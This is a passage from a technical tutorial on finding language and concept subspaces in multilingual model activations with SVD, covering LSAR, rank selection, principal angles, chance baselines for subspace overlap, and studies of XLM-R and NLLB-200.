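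It starts from the average vector of each language. Xie and colleagues computed these from 10,000 web sentences per language, with no translations. This makes the method easy to apply, but averages over unrelated web pages can differ in topic as well as in language. With $q$ languages, the averages form the columns of a $d \times q$ matrix $M$ (the transpose of the arrangement above). LSAR then looks for a vector $\mu$ that all the languages share, a matrix $M_s$ with $r$ perpendicular directions, and a matrix $\Gamma$ of coordinates for each language, so as to

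$$\text{minimise } \lVert M - \mu \mathbf{1}^\top - M_s \Gamma^\top \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to } \mu \perp \mathrm{Span}(M_s).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of $q$ ones, and the squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries. The formula approximates each language's average by the shared vector plus a combination of $r$ directions.

The solution has two stages. The first is the procedure already described: compute the average $\mu'$ of the columns, subtract it, apply SVD, and keep the first $r$ directions. This gives a simplified matrix of language averages,

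$$M' = \mu' \mathbf{1}^\top + M'_s \Gamma'^\top .$$

(Anyone who implements LSAR from the original paper should note a misprint. The algorithm divides by the number of dimensions $d$ when it computes $\mu'$, but the proof needs the number of languages, and Punglia and colleagues print it that way.)

The second stage is needed because $\mu'$ is generally not perpendicular to the directions just found. LSAR replaces it with

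$$\mu = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}, \qquad w = (M'^{+})^\top \mathbf{1},$$

where $M'^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that do not have one. It then applies SVD to $M' - \mu \mathbf{1}^\top$ to get the final directions and coordinates.

A case with two languages and two dimensions shows what this does. Let the language averages be (1, 1) and (3, 1). The first stage gives the average (2, 1) and the direction (1, 0), which are not perpendicular. The second stage replaces (2, 1) with (0, 1), the point nearest the origin on the line through the two averages. Subtracting it leaves (1, 0) and (3, 0), so the new SVD returns the direction (1, 0) again. In general, the second stage changes the shared vector and the coordinates but leaves the subspace as it was, apart from the degenerate case in which the average itself lies in that subspace. Someone who only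 wants to remove the language can therefore stop after the first stage. The advantage of $\mu$ is that it is exactly what remains of the (simplified) language averages after the removal, which is

$$a = e - M_s M_s^\top e .$$

If $r = q - 1$, removing the $r$ directions gives every language the same average. It also removes any variation along those directions among sentences of the same language.

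Xie and colleagues tested this on Tatoeba, where the task is to match sentences in 36 languages with their English translations by cosine similarity. They used four models that turn text into vectors. Only LaBSE had already been trained on pairs of translated sentences, to place translations close together. The scores are percentages of correct matches.

| | mBERT | XLM | XLM-R | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
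| original vectors | 37.5 | 28.1 | 57.7 | 95.5 |
| each language's average subtracted | 39.6 | 27.1 | 61.1 | 95.6 |
| LSAR | 44.6 | 33.2 | 65.1 | 95.5 |

Subtracting each language's own average also gives all the languages the same average, so LSAR's extra gain must come from something else, most likely from also removing variation within each language. On a harder task, where a question's correct answers are in a pool that spans eleven languages, subtracting the averages gave most of the gain that LSAR did. For a version of mBERT trained on questions in several languages, subtracting the averages raised the retrieval score from 23.4 to 44.7, and using LSAR instead raised it to 45.9.

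The part that LSAR removes seems to contain a good deal of grammar as well as the identity of the language. Similarities between languages in that part correlated at 0.64 to 0.75 with syntactic similarities from an independent database. Removing grammar too is reasonable for this use, but it matters for anyone who wants to separate language from meaning.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models are much smaller than current ones and only produce vectors or fill in missing words. The method is still useful, though. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied it to ten text-generating models to suppress language during reasoning, using last-token activations from 7,500 maths problems in eleven languages. Their inputs were translations of one another, which avoids the differences in topic.

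### Choosing a rank

Common ways to choose $r$ are to fix it in advance, as with the eight answer directions above, or to keep enough directions to reach a set share, such as 95%, of the sum of the squared singular values. Another is to look for a sharp drop in the singular values and keep the directions before it. When there is such a drop, it is the best guide, because small errors then have little effect on the subspace. One can also shuffle the concept or language labels, repeat the whole procedure, and keep only singular values larger than those from the shuffled data, which at least excludes directions no larger than noise would produce.

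The best rank can also depend on the task. When Xie and colleagues removed one, two or three directions from the vectors for the eleven-language task, the score rose only to 26.3, 28.7 and 31.5. Removing all ten raised it to 45.9. In classifying product reviews as positive or negative, however, XLM-R scored higher with two directions removed (82.4%) than with all three (81.3%). LIR did best with about 15 directions removed on Tatoeba but with only one removed on the eleven-language task.

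Some researchers avoid a cutoff by computing an *effective dimension*, a single number that is large when the singular values are similar and close to 1 when one of them dominates. Two formulas are in use:

$$D_1 = \frac{\big(\sum_k s_k\big)^2}{\sum_k s_k^2}, \qquad D_2 = \frac{\big(\sum_k s_k^2\big)^2}{\sum_k s_k^4}.$$

If $n$ singular values are equal and the rest are zero, $D_1$ and $D_2$ both equal $n$. Otherwise they can differ considerably. For the singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1, $D_1 = 13^2/103 \approx 1.64$ and $D_2 = 103^2/10{,}003 \approx 1.06$. $D_2$ is never larger than $D_1$ because squaring the singular values gives the largest more weight. For the three concepts, with singular values $\sqrt{6}$ and $\sqrt{2}$, $D_1 \approx 1.87$ and $D_2 = 1.6$.

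The second formula, usually called the participation ratio, fits better with shares of variance because it uses the squared singular values. Neither formula counts the directions that matter. A matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 has four nonzero directions, but keeping at least 95% of the variance takes only one of them, and keeping at least 99% takes three. Its participation ratio is 1.06, which is badly misleading if the three small directions distinguish hundreds of concepts from one another. To interpret a published effective dimension, readers need the formula and preferably the singular values too.

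### Limits of the method

Because the centred vectors sum to zero, $k$ values of an attribute give at most $k - 1$ directions. Eleven languages give at most ten, however the model arranges them, and with noisy averages they will nearly always fill all ten. The rank therefore depends partly on how many languages the experimenter included. The same limit applies to linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate labelled groups. On Tatoeba, LSAR did best with all 36 available directions, so that experiment could not show whether 50 or 100 would have been better with more languages. A better test is to add languages and see whether the number of directions above the noise stops growing.

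Punglia and colleagues tried to get past the ceiling. For every maths problem, they subtracted the average of its translations' activations from each translation's activation and scaled the result to length one. They then applied PCA to the vectors from all the problems together. Without the scaling, a few unusually long vectors could dominate, because SVD weights vectors by their squared length. To test the subspace, they took the difference between two translations' activations and measured what share of its squared length lay inside. In one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the share was 48% with ten directions, 57% with twenty and 74% with a hundred.

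This does not show that language has a hundred dimensions, because the language vectors for eleven languages fit into ten. Subtracting a problem's average leaves the language vector plus the interaction, which is the part that depends on both the language and the problem, so the further directions can only capture interaction. At the middle layer where each of the four models scored lowest, LSAR's ten directions captured 42% to 59% of what remained on new problems from the same collection. If the activations were additive, the figure would be close to 100%. High capture is also weak evidence that a subspace is specific to language. On a second collection of problems, ordinary PCA with no language labels captured more than LSAR in two of the four models (26.5% against 24.0%, and 34.6% against 32.8%).

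Individual singular vectors are less reliable than the subspace they span. If "bridge" and "justice" were further apart in the example, at (−1, √3, 0) and (−1, −√3, 0), the three concepts would form an equilateral triangle and both singular values would be √6. SVD could then return any two perpendicular directions in the plane, so one computer might produce an axis that separates "king" from the others while another produces one that separates "bridge" from the others.

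Nearly equal singular values cause almost as much trouble as equal ones. If noise adds 0.01 to the two off-diagonal entries of $C^\top C$ that link the first two coordinates, the axes of the equilateral triangle turn by 45 degrees. In the original example, where the squared values are 6 and 2, the same noise turns them by about 0.14 degrees. Naming a singular vector "living things", for example, is therefore risky unless its singular value is well separated from its neighbours. A cutoff between two nearly equal values is worse because it makes the subspace itself unstable.

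Even well-separated singular vectors may not match the model's features, because SVD always returns perpendicular axes. In the earlier example with "cat" at (1, 0) and "happy" at (1, 1), suppose the two strengths vary independently and by the same amount. The first singular vector lies about 32 degrees from "cat" and 13 degrees from "happy", and the second is perpendicular to the first. Neither vector matches a feature, but together they span the right plane.

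Superposition makes this worse. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) notes that the number of nonzero singular values cannot exceed the number of rows or the number of dimensions. SVD of the five pentagon directions in the toy network gives only two axes, and their singular values are equal, so even those two are arbitrary. SVD can find the space a set of features lies in, but separating more features than dimensions requires a method such as a sparse autoencoder.

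Forgetting to centre the data causes a simpler error. Suppose the three concept averages have an overall average of (0, 0, 10), so the rows are (2, 0, 10), (−1, 1, 10) and (−1, −1, 10). The squared singular values are now 300, 6 and 2. The first direction is the overall average, with 97% of the squared total, so a 95% rule would keep only that direction and discard every difference between the concepts. When the average is not perpendicular to those differences, the later directions shift too. Tezuka and Inoue don't mention centring when they describe their SVD of each language's activations. If they skipped it, a long average vector could explain part of the low dimension they found in the first and last layers.

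Finally, a subspace that SVD finds in one set of texts may not contain the same attribute in another. Punglia and colleagues computed language subspaces from competition maths problems and removed them from activations for simpler school problems. New linear probes, trained after the removal, still identified the language with more than 99.7% accuracy. The theorem behind LEACE, the erasure method from the previous section, implies that a probe trained by logistic regression cannot use the activations to tell classes apart when all the classes have the same average. Removing all ten directions would have made the averages equal if the directions had been computed from the school problems. The averages for those problems must therefore have differed in directions that SVD did not find in the competition problems. This difference can explain the probes' accuracy without a nonlinear code for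 language.

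## Comparing two subspaces: principal angles and chance

SVD returns a concept subspace and a language subspace but does not constrain the angle between them. Measuring that angle takes some care, because subspaces with several dimensions can be parallel in some directions and perpendicular in others. Interpreting it takes more care, because two unrelated subspaces in a space of thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular by chance.

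### Principal angles

One angle is enough to compare two lines through the origin, but not larger subspaces, as *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) explains. These are usually compared with a list of principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. To find each later angle, we repeat the search among directions perpendicular to those already chosen. We stop when the smaller subspace has no perpendicular directions left, so subspaces of $m$ and $n$ dimensions have $\min(m, n)$ principal angles, all between 0 and 90 degrees.

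SVD does the whole search in one step. Let the columns of $A$ be an orthonormal basis of the first subspace (perpendicular directions of length one that span it), and let the columns of $B$ be one for the second. The entries of $A^\top B$ are the dot products of every direction in $A$ with every direction in $B$. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are the cosines of the principal angles:

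$$\cos\theta_k = \sigma_k(A^\top B).$$

The principal angles are the same for any choice of orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. This is useful because individual singular vectors can be unstable even when the subspace they span is stable.

In the worked example, the concept plane has the basis (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and language has a single direction $b$, so there is only one principal angle. In the orthogonal version, $b$ is (0, 0, 1), its dot products with the two basis vectors are both zero, and the angle is 90 degrees. In the tilted version, $b$ is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and the dot products are 0.6 and 0. The singular value is 0.6, which gives an angle of about 53 degrees.

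In the earlier grid where concept and language shared the second axis, both subspaces are planes, so there are two principal angles between them. With the bases (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), the singular values are 1 and 0, so the angles are 0 and 90 degrees. The number of zero angles equals the number of dimensions the subspaces share. Two subspaces are disjoint when no principal angle is zero, and orthogonal when all of them are 90 degrees. With noisy data no angle will be exactly zero, so a practical test for disjointness checks whether the smallest angle is larger than noise would produce if the subspaces shared a direction.

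### Summaries of the angles

Researchers usually reduce the list to one number. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, add up the squared cosines. When both subspaces are spanned by axes from the same perpendicular set, this sum is the number of axes they share. It is easy to compute because it equals the sum of the squared entries of $A^\top B$.

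Dividing the sum of squared cosines by the dimension of the smaller subspace gives the average squared cosine, which runs from 0 to 1. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) uses this average to compare subspaces linked to different behaviours. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) uses a score with the same range, in which 1 means that the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one. The average squared cosine is also the average share of squared length that directions in the smaller subspace lose when we remove the larger one. In the tilted version it is 0.36, which is why removing the concept plane removed 36% of the French vector's squared length.

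A report needs the largest cosine as well as the average squared cosine, because the average can be low even when two subspaces share a direction. Suppose two 16-dimensional subspaces have one direction in common and are otherwise perpendicular. The largest cosine is 1, and the average squared cosine is 1/16, or 0.0625. The average would be the same if all sixteen cosines were 0.25. If these were concept and language subspaces, removing the language subspace in the first case would completely erase one concept direction, perhaps the only one that separates "bridge" from "justice". In the second case, it would remove about 6% of the squared length of every concept direction, and a probe could still recover all of them.

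A median angle can hide even more overlap. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (Gain, Singh and Ekbal, 2026) used the median principal angle to compare copies of one model, each fine-tuned to translate from English into a different Indian language, and found that the copies' main directions diverge in the upper layers. This may well be right, but two sixteen-dimensional subspaces could share seven directions exactly and still have a median angle of 90 degrees.

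All of these summaries give equal weight to every direction within the chosen rank, whether it accounts for half of the variation between languages or 1% of it. It is therefore worth checking where a shared direction ranks by singular value.

### Overlap by chance

To see how much overlap unrelated subspaces have, take a fixed vector $a$ of length one and a random vector $b$ of length one in $d$ dimensions. We can choose coordinates so that $a$ lies along the first axis, and then $a \cdot b$ is just the first entry of $b$. The squares of the $d$ entries of $b$ add up to 1, and no entry is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The matrix $A^\top B$ has $mn$ entries of this kind, and therefore

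$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \cos^2\theta_k\Big] = \frac{mn}{d}.$$

For two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the squared cosines of the principal angles sum to 0.0625 on average, so the average squared cosine is 16/4,096, or about 0.004.

The largest cosine needs a different calculation. Aubrun (2021), in *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections*, worked out how the angles are distributed when the dimensions are large. For two subspaces that each have $m$ dimensions, with $m$ at most half of $d$, the upper end of the distribution is at

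$$\cos\theta_1 \approx 2\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}\Big(1-\frac{m}{d}\Big)}.$$

For two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, the largest cosine is about 0.125, so even the closest pair of directions is about 83 degrees apart. The average squared cosine expected by chance is about 0.004, so a researcher who finds that value between the concept and language subspaces has found no more than two randomly chosen subspaces would give. In a space this large, we should expect the subspaces to be nearly perpendicular even if training did nothing to keep the attributes apart.

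The values expected by chance change if the activations vary in only a small part of the space. For example, if the activations effectively fill 100 dimensions and both subspaces lie within those 100, the same formulas apply with $d = 100$.

| Chance value for two 16-dimensional subspaces | in 4,096 dimensions | in 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| average squared cosine | 0.004 | 0.16 |
| average cosine | 0.05 | 0.35 |
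| largest cosine | 0.125 | 0.73 |
| smallest angle | 83° | 43° |

An average squared cosine of 0.16 is forty times the naive baseline, but here it would mean only that both attributes belong to the same narrow cloud of activations. Aubrun shows that two random subspaces that each fill half of the available dimensions have principal angles spread evenly from 0 to 90 degrees. Any two subspaces whose dimensions add up to more than the available number must share some directions.

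Real activations seem to vary mostly in a small part of the space. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) applied PCA to the residual streams of six models with 6 to 32 billion parameters. Thirty directions, out of roughly 5,000, accounted for between 40% and 90% of the variation. If the variation were spread evenly, they would account for about 0.6%. The analysis pooled all layers, so part of the variation may be differences between layers, and the figure for a single layer could be different.

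The chance value also depends on the summary. The average cosine in the table is much larger than the average squared cosine for the same subspaces, and a measure that gives some directions more weight than others has a baseline of its own. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares attention heads with a measure of the second kind. For two randomly initialised heads of 128 dimensions in a 768-dimensional stream, the expected value is

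$$\frac{128}{768 + 128 + 1} \approx 0.143,$$

and a simulation gave the same result. Counting all directions equally would give 128/768, or 0.167. Comparing a measured overlap with the baseline of another formula can therefore create or hide an effect.

### Four controls

The simplest control is to draw many pairs of random subspaces with the same dimensions as the real ones and compute the same summary for each. This shows whether the measured overlap is more than subspaces of those sizes would have by chance. Plotting all the principal angles alongside those for the random pairs is better still, because it shows whether any excess overlap comes from one shared direction or from many. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) plots the angles this way for matrices of a small model's outputs, some for ordinary continuations of a text and others for nonsensical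 ones, and finds far more overlap than expected by chance.

This control is easy to pass because chance overlap varies little in a large space. Yamagiwa and colleagues derived an approximate variance for the sum of squared cosines. For 16 dimensions in 4,096, their formula gives the average squared cosine a standard deviation of only about 0.0003 around its mean of 0.004. A measured value of 0.006 would be six standard deviations above chance but too small to matter for almost any purpose. They also warn that their formula may be a poor null hypothesis. Even for the kind of weights whose overlaps looked most random in GPT-2, the spread of overlaps was visibly different from the formula's prediction, and they recommend building a baseline from the observed weights.

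An overlap many times larger than chance can still be hard to interpret, as an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) shows. Nadaf had a 14-billion-parameter model read the same responses after instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences in activations gave a four-dimensional "persona" subspace for each of four topics. The average squared cosine between these subspaces was 0.513, which is 657 times the chance value of 4/5,120. But subspaces for style, such as formal against casual, overlapped across the same topics at 0.801, so strong overlap between topics was not specific to persona. When Nadaf then compared the shared persona subspace with the shared style subspace, the overlap was 0.182. The persona subspace therefore lies 82% outside the style subspace, yet the overlap is more than a hundred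 times larger than chance. Neither figure shows whether the overlap is small enough to ignore.

A stricter control uses random subspaces drawn from the data's own spectrum, which is how much the activations vary along each of their principal directions. Each random direction is a sum of the principal directions, each weighted by a random number times the standard deviation of the activations along it. Sixteen such directions span a random 16-dimensional subspace that favours the directions in which the activations vary most, as the real subspaces probably do. *Beyond singular value gaps in randomized subspace approximation* (2026) studies the angles of subspaces built this way, though for a different purpose. If the concept and language subspaces overlap no more than these random ones, a shared narrow cloud of activations is enough to explain the overlap. Matching the spectrum can also test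 whether the arrangement of concepts carries over from one language to another or only seems to because both clouds are narrow.

The expected squared cosine between two directions drawn from the cloud is about 1 divided by the participation ratio (the effective dimension $D_2$ of the previous section), as long as no single direction dominates. For example, a cloud spread evenly over 100 dimensions has a participation ratio of 100, so the expected squared cosine is about 0.01. For subspaces of many dimensions in an uneven cloud, simulation is safer.

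The control can mislead when the directions with the most variance have little to do with either attribute. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) trained linear probes to recognise ten languages from single words. In the middle layers of all the Qwen3 models and most of the BLOOM models tested, probes on the directions that held 98% of the variance had accuracy close to the 10% expected from guessing, while probes on the remaining 2% of the variance reached at least 99%. Two other families, OPT and XGLM, did not show this pattern. In a layer that does, subspaces drawn from the full spectrum lie mostly in directions that carry almost no information about language. These subspaces would overlap heavily with one another, so the overlap between a real language subspace and the concept subspace would fall below the baseline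 however the two were related. One remedy is to remove the dominant directions from all the activations first, then compute both the overlap and the baseline in what is left.

*Shuffled labels* test the whole procedure on real activations, but swapping the language labels within each concept doesn't work for angles. Suppose we exchange the French and Finnish labels of "bridge" in the tilted version and leave the other words alone. The new "French" average is (0.2, 0, 0.27), which is a third of its former length but points in the same direction, so its angle with the concept plane is still 53 degrees. Shuffling within concepts can show that a singular value is larger than noise would produce, but an additive grid gives nearly the same subspace with or without shuffling.

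To test the overlap, we shuffle the activations over the entire grid, so that each "concept" and each "language" becomes an arbitrary group of words. We then repeat every step, including the centring and the choice of rank. If the real subspaces overlap clearly less than the shuffled ones, arbitrary grouping of these activations doesn't explain the small overlap. Unlike random draws based on the spectrum, this control also keeps outliers and other irregularities in the data.

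Noise creates the opposite problem by making subspaces look more separate than they are. Random errors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so a badly estimated language subspace will overlap little with the concept subspace or any other. A *split-half ceiling* measures how serious this is. We estimate the language subspace separately from each half of the concepts and compute the overlap between the two estimates. For the concept subspace, we split the languages instead. Two estimates of the same subspace should have an overlap of 1, so any shortfall is due to noise or to real differences between the halves.

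Suppose the tilted example sits in a space of thousands of dimensions, and half of the squared length of each estimated language direction is noise. Its squared cosine with the concept plane falls from 0.36 to about 0.18, which makes the two attributes look more separate than they are. Two estimates of the language direction have a squared cosine of only 0.25 with each other, and this is the language direction's ceiling. We can correct for most of the drop by dividing the measured overlap by the geometric mean of the two ceilings. If the concept plane is free of noise, its ceiling is 1, the geometric mean is $\sqrt{1 \times 0.25} = 0.5$, and the corrected overlap is 0.18/0.5 = 0.36. When the ceilings are low, the correction is rough, and we cannot tell from the data whether the attributes are separate.

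A common alternative is the bootstrap, which resamples the data with replacement and repeats the analysis. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* reports that its behaviour subspaces are stable under bootstrapping. But bootstrap samples share many data points, so their subspaces agree more readily than those from two separate halves of the data.

### Answer subspaces in two artificial languages

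*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) compares overlap with two baselines in small transformers trained for the study. Each has one layer and a 128-dimensional residual stream. The models learned arithmetic modulo 113, where results wrap around to 0 after 112, in two artificial languages that share no tokens. For each of five combinations of operations, the researchers trained new models until 20 solved at least 98% of unseen problems. This took 20 runs for addition alone and 72 for addition and maximum.

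The eight-dimensional answer subspaces come from applying the SVD described in the previous section to 113 vectors in each language, one per answer. Each vector is the average of the final activations at the equals sign over all problems with that answer, minus the average over all answers in that language. Overlap is the average cosine of the eight principal angles between the two languages' subspaces. The baselines are the overlap between random eight-dimensional subspaces, computed for 2,000 pairs, and the overlap between independently trained models on the same language, computed for ten pairs.

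| Operations learned | Overlap of two languages in one model | Overlap of two models | Overlap of random subspaces | Cosine between vectors for the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| addition | 0.944 | 0.216 | 0.211 | 0.015 |
| two copies of addition | 0.928 | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.003 |
| subtraction | 0.889 | 0.215 | 0.210 | −0.008 |
| addition and subtraction | 0.855 | 0.224 | 0.210 | 0.039 |
| addition and maximum | 0.924 | 0.208 | 0.210 | 0.843 |

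Aubrun's distribution predicts an average cosine of about 0.21 for random subspaces of this size, which agrees with the simulation. The average *squared* cosine is 8/128, or 0.0625, so a reader who mistook 0.21 for a squared cosine would wrongly see it as evidence of overlap. The two languages overlap far more than either baseline in all five conditions.

The last column shows a difference that comparing subspaces can miss. In the models that learned only addition, the two languages use almost the same eight dimensions, but the vectors for the same answer are nearly perpendicular. When the researchers read one language's answers with the other's output vocabulary, they got 1.1% right, against 0.9% for guessing. Addition alone does not determine which number in one language matches which in the other, because many relabellings keep every sum correct. Learning to find the larger of two numbers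 rules those relabellings out, and the cosine between the vectors for the same answer rises to 0.843. If the researchers had averaged the two languages first, as the two-way decomposition does, about half of the variation between answers in the addition-only models would have ended up in the interaction.

In the addition models, removing the eight directions found in one language also lowered accuracy in the other by 98.9 percentage points. Removing a random subspace, or one from another model, lowered it by 0.1 points. The difference was smaller in the models that had learned addition and maximum, where removing a random subspace lowered accuracy by 23.4 points and removing the other language's subspace lowered it by 97.9.

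The result is not very sensitive to the choice of eight directions. For the addition models, the overlap was 0.577 with two directions, 0.833 with four, 0.932 with sixteen and 0.931 with thirty-two. These figures are not directly comparable, because chance overlap rises from about 0.10 with two directions to about 0.44 with thirty-two. The low value for two directions may come from cutting between nearly equal singular values. These models represent numbers as positions on several circles, each spanning two dimensions, and the top circle may differ between the two languages.

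The baselines don't rule out the-possibility that some of the 0.944 overlap arises because both languages share the same model's activations, which may vary mostly along a few directions in a small model that does little besides arithmetic. Comparing separately trained models doesn't test this, because they needn't use the same coordinates and their overlap would be close to random even if each stored its answers in the same way. Random subspaces with the data's own spectrum would show how much of the 0.944 this could produce. A split-half comparison within one language would show how much of the gap between 0.944 and 1 is noise.

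Both subspaces carry the same attribute, the answer. Their overlap is good evidence that these models represent answers in a shared subspace across the two languages, as a single concept subspace would require. It does not show where the models represent which language is being used, because centring within each language removed that difference before the SVD.

### Choosing the losing result in advance

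A researcher could search through dozens of layers, several ranks and at least four ways to summarise the angles, and find a combination that supports almost any conclusion. To guard against this, Nadaf decided beforehand that an overlap of 0.30 or more between persona and style would count against treating them as distinct, although that limit is lenient. A test for concept and language could go as follows.

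1. Choose the model, layer, token position and ranks before computing any angles. Commit to reporting the largest cosine and the average squared cosine.
2. Compute the split-half ceilings for both subspaces. If either average squared cosine is below 0.8, say, stop and collect more data, because a small overlap would mean little.
3. Compute the overlap between the concept and language subspaces from the same halves, correct the average for noise, and compare it with all three baselines.
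4. Count it against disjointness if the largest cosine between concept and language is as high as the cosines between two estimates of the same subspace. The data then cannot distinguish that direction from a shared one.
5. Count it against orthogonality if the corrected average squared cosine exceeds a limit fixed beforehand, such as 0.05. This applies even if a narrow cloud explains the overlap, since removing the language would still damage the concepts.
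6. Count it against the idea that training separates the attributes if the overlap is no lower than with labels shuffled over the whole grid.

The limit of 0.05 is a judgement about how much damage is tolerable, and editing a model may require a lower limit than describing it. If two subspaces overlap about as much as random subspaces of the full space, they would pass the test for orthogonality, but this would not show that the model had learned to separate them.

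## Language and meaning: what the measurements show

Only one of the main geometric studies of language and meaning measures angles between a concept subspace and a language subspace. The others compare the clouds of activations that different languages produce, or divide the variance into parts, so they mostly provide evidence about additivity. The studies also use two kinds of model. An *encoder* processes a whole text at once and turns it into vectors, which are used to fill in missing words or as input to a translation system. A *decoder*, the kind of model behind chatbots, predicts each token from the earlier ones. The most detailed measurements come from encoders, so they are only indirect evidence about the models that most people now use.

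### One cloud, shifted for each language

The oldest of these studies, from 2022, used XLM-R, a 12-layer encoder that fills in missing words in 100 languages. Chang and colleagues ran web text in 88 of these languages through the model and recorded the activations of 262,000 tokens per language. They centred each language's activations before applying SVD, so each subspace captures the variation within one language. They then asked whether this variation looks the same in every language.

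One test used perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting missing words. Perplexity rose only slightly when the researchers projected a language's activations onto that language's own subspace, but far more when they projected them onto another language's subspace. Much of the larger increase came from the position of the other language's subspace, which passed through that language's average activation. When the researchers moved that subspace to pass through the original language's average, perplexity in the middle layers was only moderately higher than with the original language's own subspace.

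In a second test, the researchers directly measured the distance between the shapes of two languages' clouds, ignoring their averages. To make the distances interpretable, they calculated how much they would have to rotate or stretch a single cloud to put it the same distance from its original shape. In layers six to eleven, the average distance between two languages was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees. These are not principal angles, and they slightly overstate how similar the clouds are. For Spanish and Chinese in layer eight, the distance was equivalent to a rotation of two degrees, but also to multiplying or dividing the spread along every axis by 1.53, which looks like a much larger difference.

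The result matters for additivity. Subtracting the average for language $j$ from an activation leaves

$$h_{ij} - (m + v_j) = u_i + r_{ij},$$

so if there were no interaction, every language would have exactly the same cloud after centring. Similar clouds are therefore what an additive model would produce. They are weak evidence for it, though, because two clouds can have the same shape while the concepts sit in different places within them, as happened in the addition-only models in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*. Chang and colleagues used unrelated web pages for each language, so they could not check whether translations landed in the same place.

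Their experiments did show that the language averages affect the model's output. Adding the difference between two languages' averages to the activations at one layer made the model predict more words from the target language. When the researchers also projected the activations onto the target language's subspace, the share of predictions in that language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%, and the share in the original language's vocabulary fell from 75% to 21%.

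Chang and colleagues also applied linear discriminant analysis to the languages. Along the first few directions, languages grouped loosely by family in the middle layers and more by script in the early layers and the last one. The directions hardly changed between layers five and nine. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes a similar pattern in large language models, with languages "largely separable" but overlapping more when they are linguistically similar. Some of that overlap may come from spelling conventions, such as German's capitalization of all nouns. In both cases the overlap is between languages, so it does not affect whether languages as a group are separate from concepts.

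Chang and colleagues write in the abstract of their XLM-R study that the model encodes information along "orthogonal language-sensitive and language-neutral axes". The language-neutral axes carry a token's position in the text and its part of speech. The study did not measure a subspace for word meanings. Chang and colleagues also warn that the orthogonality could be due to chance, and that they had picked features with little correlation. They have much stronger evidence for a common cloud than for orthogonality.

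### How much of a translation model is additive

Mathewson used translated words to measure the interaction between language and meaning in the encoder of NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta that covers 200 languages. The model was a version with 600 million parameters, and the words expressed 101 concepts in 135 languages. The concepts come from the Swadesh list, a standard list of basic vocabulary such as "water", "dog" and "night". Mathewson recorded each word's activation in the last layer, averaging over its tokens if it had more than one, and applied the two-way decomposition to the full grid of concepts and languages.

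He did this with each word on its own and again with the word in the sentence "I saw a ___ near the river." The last row of the table gives the shares that unrelated random vectors would produce on average. A grid of this size has 13,634 degrees of freedom: 100 for concepts, 134 for languages and 13,400 for the interaction.

| Share of variance | Concept | Language | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
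| words on their own | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| words in an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |
| random vectors | 0.7% | 1.0% | 98.3% |

Both attributes account for far more variance than random vectors would give them, so the additive description captures something real. But Mathewson's claim that the encoder implements an "additive language-shift plus conceptual-manifold geometry" is generous. In both settings the interaction is larger than the language part, and in the English sentence it is more than eight times as large. (As explained earlier, none of these shares shows whether the concept and language subspaces are perpendicular.)

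In the second row, the surrounding sentence was in English for all 135 languages. A Finnish word, for example, appeared in the middle of an English sentence, with the input labelled as Finnish. This shared context would bring the languages' averages closer together, so the row is not evidence that language matters less in context. A Finnish word in a Finnish sentence might well carry more information about its language than the word alone, but the experiment did not test this.

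Mathewson gives some evidence that the interaction is more than an accumulation of accidents, such as poor translations. He compared the interaction vectors for pairs of related concepts within each language and found an average cosine of 0.17, against almost exactly zero for unrelated pairs. So when one word in a language departs from the additive prediction, words with related meanings tend to depart in a similar direction. The effect is modest, but purely random errors would not produce it.

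Some concepts also fit the additive picture much better than others. After removing three dominant directions from the activations, Mathewson computed the average cosine between a concept's activations in different languages. It was 0.91 for "night" and 0.12 for "louse". Words for people averaged 0.77, while pronouns and words such as "this" averaged 0.45. Languages differ in the distinctions their pronouns make (some have separate words for a "we" that includes the listener and a "we" that does not), so these words are only rough translations of one another. Ambiguous English words on the list, such as "bark" and "lie", cause a similar problem. Part of the interaction therefore comes from the words themselves and would appear even in a model that represented their meanings perfectly.

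Subtracting the language averages makes the concepts easier to tell apart. Mathewson divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between translations of the same concept. For words on their own, this ratio rose from 1.15 to 2.46 when he subtracted each language's average, and shuffled concept labels gave 1.01. However, nearly half of the gain came from subtracting the overall average, which contains no information about any particular language and on its own raised the ratio to 1.76. In the English sentence, where language accounts for little of the variance, the ratio rose only from 2.25 to 2.69.

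Language also seems to occupy fewer directions than meaning. For words on their own, the participation ratio ($D_2$ in the earlier notation) was 13.3 for the language vectors and 38.7 for the concept vectors. The ten largest directions accounted for 66.6% of the variation between languages but 40.1% of that between concepts. The number of vectors does not explain this difference, since there were more languages than concepts.

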